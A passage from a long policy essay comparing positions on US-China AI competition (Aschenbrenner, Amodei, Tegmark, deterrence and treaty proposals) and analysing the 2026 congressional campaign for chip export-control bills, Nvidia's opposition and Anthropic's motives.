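Aschenbrenner would use some of the American lead for safety. He suggests that the leader might pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, or devote much of its compute to alignment research. But he meets the test of lasting superiority, because he wants the lead to outlast the pause. The United States would use that lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, and he credits American economic and military preeminence with keeping the peace so far.

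It is harder to say whether he regards China as an enemy by nature. He cites the record of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), from the deaths under Mao to the detention of a million Uyghurs. But he also writes that he does not know the party's intentions, and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. He fears the party because of how dictators have usually behaved. On that reasoning, the enemy is a form of government, which can change, though he does not expect China's to.

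He is blunter about negotiation, saying that some people's hope for a safety treaty "seems fanciful". He argues that once both governments take AI seriously enough to fear it, they will also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Either could then break out of an agreement and reach superintelligence before the other responded. He cites climate treaties as an easier problem that governments have handled badly. He objects to a deal between close rivals in the early phase, but thinks a country far enough ahead could offer others the peaceful benefits of AI in return for a promise not to build weapons with it, as the United States did with nuclear technology.

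### Amodei's entente

Amodei described his plan for dealing with rival powers in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, quotes the central passage in his reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

In Amodei's "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition uses AI to gain "robust military superiority". It also offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries, provided they support its effort to promote democracy. This isolates the remaining adversaries until they are better off accepting the same bargain and giving up competition with the democracies. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union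 collapsed.

The plan plainly involves denial. It also aims at lasting superiority, since the democracies are supposed to keep the upper hand forever, although Amodei says that even a temporary advantage would help. It does not treat any country as an enemy by nature, since every adversary can eventually join. Whether it rejects negotiation depends on what counts as negotiating. The coalition makes the adversary an offer, but it sets the terms, and an adversary that refuses faces a stronger army, so a Chinese official could reasonably call the offer an ultimatum.

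Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) keeps his earlier division between democracies and autocracies but adds limits. It describes powerful AI as a "rite of passage" for the whole species. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That would rule out some of what a coalition with overwhelming power might do, at least to its own citizens.

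In *2028 AI Leadership*, published in May 2026, Anthropic still hoped for "a commanding lead by 2028", which it said would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with the CCP. By September, Amodei had dropped the position he took at Davos and proposed coordinating with Beijing. His views on denying China chips have hardly changed since 2024, but he no longer presents joining the coalition or facing it as China's only options.

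### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark calls the entente a delusion. He thinks the race to AGI is what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose everything if either finishes, rather than an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His reason is that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

He gives several reasons for that judgement. Most so-called alignment work trains a chatbot not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Researchers still cannot properly measure, or even define, a language model's goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and people know even less about controlling such a system. He adds that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

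Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific tasks, such as developing medicines or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Developers would have to give quantitative guarantees, comparable to the limits on how often a jet engine may fail. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for AGI, so nobody could deploy it. For potentially uncontrollable systems, the standards would also cover development. The United States and China would later harmonise their rules and, in his words, start "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following them. He objects to the two largest powers using pressure on each other, but not to pressure as such.

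One commenter answered that the dispute depends on whether a loss of control is a greater danger than near-permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and the chance of lasting authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. Another reader pointed out that the race does not look suicidal to someone who expects to build AGI safely inside a sealed laboratory and test it there before release.

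A simple calculation helps to separate these disagreements. Let the outcome in which a country builds AGI and keeps control of it be worth 1 to that country, and a loss of control be worth 0. An agreement under which nobody builds AGI is worth *a*, and a rival's controlled AGI is worth *l*, which is less than 1. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds AGI can control it, and *r* the chance that the rival builds it even if the country holds back. Racing, for a country that is sure to win, is then worth *p*. Holding back is worth

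(1 − r) × a + r × p × l.

If the rival is certain to go ahead, *r* is 1 and holding back is worth only *p* × *l*, which is always less than *p*, so a country does better to race even if control is unlikely. The danger of AGI therefore does not by itself give a country reason to stop. Tegmark's argument also requires that China be fairly likely to stop if America does. He argues that it would, because safety standards serve each country's own interest.

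Suppose that the chance of controlling AGI is 50 per cent (*p* = 0.5) and that a world without AGI is worth 0.8. If a Chinese-controlled AGI is worth 0.5 to Americans, holding back is better if the chance that China goes ahead is below about 55 per cent. If it is worth nothing to them, the limit falls to about 38 per cent. In this example, even extreme hatred of the Chinese government changes the answer only when the chance that China goes ahead is between those two figures. But if control is 90 per cent likely, racing is better whatever China does, which is the position of a reader who trusts the sealed laboratory.

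The calculation favours racing by assuming that the racer wins and leaving out Tegmark's point that a race makes control less likely.

### Deterrence instead of dominance

In their strategy of March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the idea that a bid for AI dominance would provoke rivals to sabotage it, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this system mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would perish. They argue that, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, the great powers are already in this position.

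The plan includes denying access, but mostly to terrorists and rogue states. An American bid for dominance would face the same threat of sabotage as a Chinese one, so lasting superiority is not a goal of the plan, though it encourages each state to strengthen its economy and armed forces with AI. It treats China as a rival that can weigh consequences and hold back. Deterrence can work without a treaty but does not rule one out.

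Bombing a data centre is nonetheless a far more hostile act than refusing a chip licence. The four tests do not measure willingness to use force, so a position can pass as moderate on all of them and still carry a serious risk of war.

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, also promotes the strategy in language that the strategy's argument only partly supports. It urges policymakers to adopt the strategy "to ensure U.S. leadership" as well as a good future for the world. "Leadership" could mean merely being ahead, which the strategy allows, but a member of Congress might easily take it to mean the dominance that the strategy warns against.

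### Proposals that would bind both countries

MIRI's draft treaty meets the denial test of hawkishness but fails every other test. Its limits would bind the United States as well as China, a company in California would lose more under it than most companies in Shenzhen, and it cannot work unless the Chinese government agrees to it.

Some proposals for a halt rely more on American power. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) argues that the United States should make sure nobody builds superintelligence, while American start-ups develop more limited AI and chip production returns home. The delay would give researchers time to learn to control AI and institutions time to protect workers. The article notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has wished for ten years in which to work on such problems. But it also says that, if necessary, the United States can stop China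 "or anyone else" without their agreement, so the halt it wants for everyone could be imposed by means as coercive as any in the entente.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) summarises his reasons. He believes superintelligence is probably only a few years away, that no likely path through it is safe, and that a race could lead to anything from mass unemployment to a third world war. Under his "Plan A", both countries would also make their AI research radically transparent.

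Readers of the plan have asked what would happen if the deal failed. While everyone was under the same cap, Chinese laboratories could catch up with American ones, and open research would keep anyone from pulling ahead again. If the agreement then collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence instead of a few. This is a serious drawback, and it explains why someone who wants a deal might also want to keep a chip lead in case the deal fails. But China would have less reason to sign a deal that left it permanently behind, so keeping the lead could prevent a deal.

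### The dispute among effective altruists

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Many of its members work on AI risk, and they have argued about China for years. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Members of a forum for effective altruists then debated whether their movement had encouraged the recommendation.

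One critic called the export controls "a pretty central example of hawkishness towards China", having mostly heard people justify them as a way to beat China in AI. The critic also repeated a rumour that several leaders in the movement's policy circles broadly agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, gave it even odds of being true, and asked those leaders to clarify their views. The critic was about 80 per cent confident that Anthropic had often justified building powerful models by the need to beat China. All of this is hearsay, though the claim about Anthropic fits what Amodei has since argued in public.

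Another member remembered CSET's early years differently. Under Jason Matheny, this member said, CSET had a reputation for opposing escalation. It had done research to show that Chinese AI was less advanced than people in Washington believed, partly because its staff thought false fears made an arms race more likely. A third member was grateful to Helen Toner, a CSET researcher, for her many attempts to dispel hawkish attitudes to China, but had also heard people worried about existential risk express very hawkish opinions at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas.

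Both accounts of CSET can be true. Its researchers supported denying China some technology while trying to stop Americans from exaggerating the Chinese threat. The member who defended them conceded that the effect of their work on export controls was more ambiguous, and recalled that some of them liked the controls because they would set China back without speeding up American AI. That reason makes sense for someone who fears AI itself, but little sense for someone who just wants America to win. However, this is one person's recollection, and CSET put supply-chain security first in its published case for the controls.

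The finding that China was behind could also support either policy. It made a crash programme look unnecessary, but suggested that China would struggle to replace the chips and tools that America withheld.

Other critics on the forum made a stronger claim. One called export controls "a declaration of hostility" and thought they were enough to start an arms race. This critic argued that by forcing the two economies apart, the controls leave each country with less to lose and more to gain from a race, making them the worst possible policy for preventing one. The other person in the exchange, who understood an arms race as the rapid production of weapons, asked whether trade restrictions could be enough to cause one. Testing the critic's prediction requires evidence about how Beijing and American companies responded. If the prediction is right, the supporters either accepted the risk of a race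 or failed to see it, but that does not show they wanted one.

The members also disagreed about how bad a Chinese victory would be, the value *l* in the earlier calculation. One wrote that pushing for an arms race would be wrong even if there were only a 5 per cent chance that alignment is hard. Another replied that many people in policy consider an AI aligned with "China's values" about as bad as an AI that nobody controls. For them, a 5 per cent risk of disaster would be worth taking to avoid a larger risk of Chinese control. The answer was that China's values presumably include people staying alive and mostly having good experiences. Someone who equates Chinese rule with extinction comes close to treating China as an enemy by nature, and support for chip controls does not require anything like that belief.

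Several members tried to explain why people in policy seemed more hawkish than the rest of the movement. Their likeliest explanation is that appearing friendly to China does a person great harm in Washington, especially if that person also says that AI will be extremely powerful. People may therefore take a hard line to be heard, and some may come to believe it. Another member thought that beating China had been a mainstream aim in the movement until about the time ChatGPT came out, and that policy staff were slower to change their minds.

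The division persists. Tegmark later sorted people in AI safety into those who want to race to superintelligence "safely" and those who do not want to race at all. The person who shared his post in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism, and the vast majority of its money and influence, was in the racing camp, and no longer really identified with the movement. Tegmark's categories are useful for the question he cares about, but they have no obvious place for someone who opposes a race and still wants to keep chips from China.

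### Speaking of "China" as one actor

Hostility can also come from careless wording. In August 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that China had made several efforts to preserve its access to chips, including smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit, and investing in its own chip industry. An AI safety researcher wrote to the Center to object and published the letter.

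The researcher asked whom "China" referred to, since smugglers, private companies and ministries had done these things for different reasons. The researcher also pointed out that Nvidia, an American company, had designed the chips that fell just under the limit, and that Google and Microsoft were competing with each other for chips more directly than either was with Alibaba. The researcher thought "people and organisations in China" would have been more accurate, and feared that talk of a contest between two nations makes it harder to think clearly and hides outcomes that would benefit both. According to the letter, companies were driving any AI race at that time, and governments were as likely to defuse it as to make it worse.

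One reader agreed with much of this but thought it understated the role of governments. Taiwan's government, for example, provided half of the money to start TSMC. Another reader said that most people who talk about American success in AI mean the success of American companies, which pay taxes in the United States, obey its laws, and would provide it with strategic assets in a conflict, even if the government never owns them.

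The complaint about the newsletter was fair, but governments have since become more directly involved. In 2026 China's planning commission vetted every purchase of H200s, so "China limited those imports" is accurate. Saying that China smuggles chips would still require evidence that the state directed the smugglers. Writers who don't separate the state's actions from the smugglers' make the whole country look like a single opponent, even when they don't see it that way.

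### The positions compared

In the table, "open" means that a position does not commit its holder either way.

| Position | Denies a capability | Seeks lasting superiority | Treats China as an enemy by nature | Rejects negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for chip controls, with nothing added | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, above all laboratory secrets | Yes | Partly; he distrusts dictatorships but is unsure of the CCP's intentions | Yes, between close rivals |
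| Amodei's entente, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No; adversaries can join | Partly; the coalition sets the terms |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes | Open | No | No |
| Khan's Senate testimony, 2021 | Yes | Open | No | No |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Yes, mainly to rogue actors | No | No | Open |
| Tegmark's tool AI, 2024 | Yes, AGI for everyone until it is safe | No | No | No |
| RealClearWire, 2025 | Yes, superintelligence for everyone | No | Open | No, but with a threat of force |
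| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Yes, large training runs for everyone | No | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's Plan A, 2026 | Yes, rapid progress for both countries | No | No | No |

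## The campaign in Congress and the alliance with security hawks

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of coalition he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Some southern states made liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors were closed. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to offer them.

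The details of such a law matter to both groups. Bootleggers benefit from closing the shops, but a law that stopped people drinking on Sundays would ruin them. Baptists who look only at the law's name may end up with one that just moves the drinking elsewhere.

In Bruce Yandle's account of regulation, "Baptists" support a law on moral grounds and "bootleggers" support it because they profit from it. In the campaign for chip laws, AI safety groups are the natural Baptists. American AI developers could be the bootleggers, since they compete with Chinese laboratories for customers and with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. Anthropic may be both. But the politicians who led the campaign in Congress don't sell chips or models. Senators who want military superiority over China are more like a second group of Baptists, who support the same law for different reasons. Safety groups therefore face a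 risk that Yandle's account leaves out, that their allies may be sincere and want something different.

### The GAIN AI Act

*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so a measure inside it does not have to win a vote of its own. The House and Senate each write a version and then negotiate a final text. Opponents can quietly defeat a measure at that stage by persuading the negotiators to leave it out.

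In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, a bill sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana that would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. According to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland, Nvidia then led a lobbying effort against it with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Huang had told reporters at the time that the bill was "detrimental" to the United States, but he told Banks that he did not recall saying so.

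The final defence bill did limit American investment in advanced technologies produced in China, MeriTalk reports. Congress was willing to act against China, but it dropped the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia and the White House both opposed. Banks, the act's sponsor, says that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales adopted its core principles, and the rule's condition on American supply partly supports his claim.

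### From Davos to the Senate

Amodei called the H200 sales "crazy" that month in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and, you know, bragging", as PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* reports.

The comparison is poor because North Korea could threaten a city with a nuclear weapon on the day it arrived, whereas a buyer needs thousands of H200s to train a dangerous model, and the chips also have ordinary uses such as running shopping recommendations. China also already has nuclear weapons and capable AI. Amodei's explanation was better. He said that the United States was many years ahead in making chips, and that future models would amount to a country of geniuses "under the control of one country or another". This argument is about which state holds power, so a senator who had never worried about AI escaping human control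 could accept all of it.

Congress was already working on a response to the H200 decision. A Lawfare commentary says the Trump administration had "upended" a bipartisan consensus for restricting chips, and describes a bipartisan effort in Congress to limit the new policy. Brian Mast, who later released the licensing records, introduced the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Representative Young Kim called the bill an "essential layer of congressional oversight" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

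Banks introduced the Senate version on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, as co-lead. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it and lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as original cosponsors. By mid-July the managers of the Senate's defence bill had agreed to include it along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Anthropic supports all three.

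### What the three bills would do

The AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid exports of the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, to China and other "countries of concern", but allow sales of less advanced chips under licence. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, take up scarce factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or let unauthorized parties use the chips remotely. FDD Action's summary of the April bill also lists a requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice before an approval. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, so the bill could still allow the H200 sales that Amodei called crazy.

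The certification also changed between April and July. The April bill required Commerce to certify that the buyer would not support a foreign adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, according to *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The July summary mentions only compliance with existing limits on users and uses. That looks easier to certify, because Commerce writes many of those limits itself.

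Accounts of how long the ban would last conflict:

- Banks's office said in July that the bill extends Trump's existing prohibition for 18 months. *Tech* (2026), a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted the next day, says that senators had cut the period from two years.
- Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, applies the 18 months to the time Congress has to review a licence. This is probably a confusion with the ban, since FDD Action gives the notice period as 30 days.
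- Lau and colleagues describe an updated version, circulating in November, that would ban the most advanced chips permanently.
- Eastland wrote on 4 December, after the last committee chairman had approved the bills, that the ban would last "at least 18 months".

Eastland's account is the latest, and "at least" may mean that the administration could extend the ban. It could also reflect a compromise between the July text and the permanent version. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so the ban's length was still unconfirmed.

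Whether the ban lasts 18 months or is permanent matters a good deal for the safety argument. If Trump signs the defence bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would end in June 2028, while he is still in office and in the middle of the 2026 to 2030 period that Amodei expects to be decisive. Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the short ban would mainly stop him from changing his mind during that time. A permanent ban would also bind his successors until Congress repealed it.

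The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce rule that took effect in November already covers some of this use, but an administration can change a rule without congressional approval.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a House version that would require covered chips, before export, to have a feasible way of verifying their location. According to Kasanmascheff, licence holders would have to report credible signs that a chip had reached the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism. The version now heading for the defence bill would accept either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". The second option could be much weaker, depending on how Commerce defines it, since checking a company's stock records is different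 from checking where its chips are.

Nvidia and other members of an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use its own software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. The announcement makes it hard for Nvidia to keep claiming that tracking is infeasible, though the company could still object to a particular method or its cost.

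The MATCH Act would have American officials first negotiate with allies to bring their restrictions on chipmaking tools into line with Washington's. If the allies did not go far enough, the administration would apply American controls to foreign companies' products. This would put pressure on Tokyo Electron and on ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version would have forbidden such companies to service restricted machines already in China. The revised version lets them do so with US permission, which matters because lithography machines need regular maintenance. For someone who wants to preserve the American chip lead, this is the most far-reaching of the three bills, but it also depends most on allies.

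### Anthropic leaves its trade association

In early September the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association, wrote to both armed services committees asking them to strip the three bills from the defence package. ITI's members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. It said the measures would hurt American dominance in global markets, and called 18 months "an eternity". Anthropic ended its membership over the letter, as Curi reported on 8 September.

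An ITI spokesperson said that Anthropic had left because of "the broad consensus position" of the other members. Anthropic lost whatever influence it had inside ITI, including on issues unrelated to chips, and ITI could no longer claim to speak for every major AI developer.

OpenAI remained a member and moved more cautiously. In March 2025 it had told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. The AI policy framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line on strengthening export controls and did not mention China. In October, Politico reported that OpenAI had gone quiet. Stan quotes a congressional aide who complained in the report, "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it." A lobbyist said the company did not want to challenge President Trump.

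OpenAI also had business reasons for caution. Nvidia had completed a $30 billion investment in it in February. In August Nvidia agreed to be the only chip supplier at a data centre that OpenAI will lease in Ohio, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase. These deals don't prove that Nvidia influenced OpenAI's position. OpenAI told Politico at the time that effective export controls were still part of its strategy for American leadership.

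On 12 November, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI privately backed tighter controls. Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, repeats Bloomberg's account without independently confirming it. OpenAI had reportedly been weighing the measures for months, so its support may have been a considered decision. But supporting the bills was much safer by mid-November than in October.

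### The Nvidia scandal and the midterms

On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset and was close to Huang. Megaspeed was a large buyer of Nvidia chips, and American authorities were already investigating whether it had diverted some to China. Huang admitted to an affair with her on 8 November, resigned four days later, and returned as chief executive by 23 November after Trump lobbied the board. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

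The scandal drew attention to how the Commerce Department had handled the company. Lau and colleagues, citing the Times, report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified that the head of export controls had given him permission to discuss the investigation with enforcement officials, according to a congressional summary from early December. The officials told Teter that sharing information on an open case would be "highly unusual", according to The Straits Times. Banks and Warren cited the scandal in a joint appeal for their bill, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, cited Megaspeed in support of the MATCH Act.

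The midterm elections fell on 3 November, between the first report and Huang's admission. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 Senate majority. The new members take their seats in January, so they will not vote on this year's defence bill if the present Congress finishes it. But Republicans now had less to gain from blocking the chip measures, because Democrats could bring them back within weeks. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, promised to work to keep the provisions in the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Mike Johnson, the current Republican speaker, also supported adding chip restrictions.

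The White House had helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act, but it added language on foreign data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, and its officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it. The administration was still not eager for more controls. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

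On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the three bills in the defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval needed. On 4 December negotiators were still preparing to release the package. Both chambers then have to pass it and the president has to sign it, so none of the bills is law yet.

### The two coalitions

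Supporters disagree about the bills' purpose. Banks says that the winner of an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party will determine "the future of global military superiority". Warren worries that China will copy American technology and put American companies out of business. OpenAI uses the safety argument about time. Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of a conservative think tank, and American Compass, a conservative group that favours industrial policy, also support the bills.

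Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety organization, gave reasons similar to Banks's when it endorsed all three bills in July, in Rocco's statement *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The organization's president, Brad Carson, said that access to advanced chips and tools could help competitors such as China threaten American leadership in AI. The statement also warns of Chinese military modernization, but does not mention accidents, loss of control or time for safety research.

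Nvidia leads the opposition to export controls, and has a public argument as well as a commercial interest. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Huang told Congress that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry and leave China leading the world's AI infrastructure. Amodei argued in January that selling chips would strengthen China's chip industry, which both men say they want to avoid.

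ITI opposes all three bills, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, has raised concerns about the cost of complying with the Chip Security Act. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, makes the industry's case to conservative readers and asks negotiators to leave the chip measures out of the NDAA. Beijing has its own reasons for opposing the bills, and in July it denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

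ITI claims wide support across the business sector, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's position on the chip bills is less clear. The Chamber's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asks negotiators to remove some provisions, including restrictions on share buybacks by defence contractors and broader Pentagon rights to contractors' technical data. Those objections do not establish that the Chamber opposes the chip bills.

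### How much the safety groups mattered

All three measures were already in the Senate package in July, when the bills' supporters could not have relied on the scandal. This is the best evidence that the campaign had some strength without it. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill and the Senate's version had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

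But safety groups were only one part of that campaign. The July news report credits "China hawks" who had spent months pushing the measures, which it calls top priorities for lawmakers of both parties. Banks had been working on chip legislation since the GAIN AI Act. He, Warren and their cosponsors had enough military and economic reasons to write the AI OVERWATCH Act without advice about superintelligence.

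Getting into the Senate package also did not guarantee success, since the GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate before negotiators dropped it. In 2026 the bills survived negotiations, after Nvidia had lost much of its standing in Washington and the White House had started suggesting changes. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports that Owen Tedford, an analyst at the Washington consultancy Beacon Research, saw a clear increase in momentum after the scandal. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing anger at Nvidia in both parties. Most of what changed between the defeat in 2025 and the clearance in December 2026 therefore had little to do with AI safety.

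The AI companies probably helped in a smaller way. Supporters in Congress had counted on OpenAI, and the aide who complained about its silence evidently thought its support mattered. When Nvidia and the trade associations say that controls will damage American AI, a lawmaker can answer that leading AI developers want the controls. Anthropic took a public risk by giving lawmakers that answer before the scandal. OpenAI's later, private support was less useful.

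The safety groups and Anthropic probably made the bills somewhat easier to defend, but the scandal and the election probably did more to get them past the final negotiators. No one can know what would have happened that autumn without Megaspeed. If Congress would have approved the bills without the safety groups' support, the groups bear less responsibility for the bills' effects, good or bad.

### What the alliance costs

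The most visible drawback of the alliance is a provision in the bill itself. The July version of the AI OVERWATCH Act orders the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for the whole government to win the AI race against China. A safety group that endorses the full bill endorses that order too. For anyone who sees the race as the main danger, this is a large concession in return for a chip ban that may last only 18 months.

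The bills also restrict Chinese developers without regulating the conduct of American ones. As their sponsors describe them, none requires a company to test a model, report an accident or slow its training. The safety case for a chip lead depends on such caution, but Banks's stated goal of "continued American AI dominance" does not.

Allies may also negotiate away terms that matter to safety groups. Someone who mainly wants to stop Trump from selling Blackwells could accept a ban that ends while he is still president. Someone who fears what AI will be able to do in 2029 needs a longer one. But a longer ban would make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach, because a president could not offer China advanced chips in return for limits on AI unless Congress first changed the law. A safety group has to weigh that drawback against the benefits of a longer ban, while a hawk who expects no agreement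 can ignore it.

The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a chip ban has the same effect whoever votes for it. If a chip lead does reduce the risk, it does so whatever Banks's reasons for preserving it. Safety groups are small and can deliver few votes, so if they waited for a majority that shared their reasons, there would be no law during the years they consider most dangerous.

The alliance may help with other measures. Kraus says the defence bill that became law in December 2025 made significant changes to both AI safety policy and China policy, so one bill can include both. In November a group of House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb the dangers of AI without sacrificing American leadership. Safety groups that have worked with such members on chips will find it easier to approach them about testing. But Banks and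 the other hawks are not obliged to support safety measures in return, and compulsory testing would slow the American companies they want to win.

The case for the alliance is strongest for the Chip Security Act. A government that can verify where chips are could use the same technology to check compliance with the kind of international AI agreement MIRI wants, although the act covers only exported chips and a treaty would also have to cover chips inside the United States. The case is weaker for the AI OVERWATCH Act because of the victory strategy. A safety group could support the ban while objecting to the strategy, but the endorsement from Americans for Responsible Innovation contains no such objection.

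## The charge of commercial self-interest

Anthropic sells AI models, and it wants the law to keep chips from some of its competitors. In Yandle's terms, it could be a Baptist (supporting the controls on moral grounds), a bootlegger (supporting them for profit), or both. People who accuse it of self-interest often treat three separate claims as one: that Anthropic benefits from chip controls, that it supports them for that reason, and that the controls are therefore bad.

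### Benefit, motive and merit

Finding out whether Anthropic benefits from the controls requires comparing its likely sales and costs with and without them. Its intentions are irrelevant to this question, because a company can profit from a rule without knowing the rule exists.

To find out why Anthropic supports the controls, someone has to ask what it would do if they brought it no profit. Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can look for occasions when profit and the company's stated reasons point in different directions. Conduct that both motives predict tells them very little. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that Anthropic only wants the money. The reader thinks that a company after money would back chip controls with a probability of 80 per cent, and a company afraid of what China might do with AI would back them with a probability of 90 per cent. On learning that Anthropic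 backs them, the reader should lower the odds of a purely commercial motive only to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47 per cent.

If Anthropic did something that a profit-seeker would do only 10 per cent of the time and a worried company half the time, the same calculation would put the probability that it is a profit-seeker at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent. A few decisions that cost the company money are therefore better evidence of its motives than any number of policy papers.

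Neither finding would show that the controls are bad. A brewer who reports a rival's contaminated vats may only want to sell more beer, but the vats are still contaminated. The controls' effect on risk depends on whether access to chips determines who is at the frontier of AI, whether the American lead lasts, and what American companies do with it, and people with no money at stake can be wrong about all three.

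A company's motives affect how far to trust what it says about itself. Only Anthropic knows what it spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only Anthropic can count the exchanges with its models that it attributes to Alibaba. Someone who suspects its motives should discount those figures, but has much less reason to discount an outside analyst's estimate of how many chips Huawei makes.

### What Anthropic could gain

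The largest possible gain for Anthropic is weaker competition. If Chinese laboratories have less compute, their next models will probably be worse or arrive later, and Anthropic can charge more for models that few others can match. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites reports that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August, up from $47 billion in May. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. At the August sales rate, a policy that protected 1 per cent of revenue would be worth $650 million a year, which could repay a great deal of lobbying.

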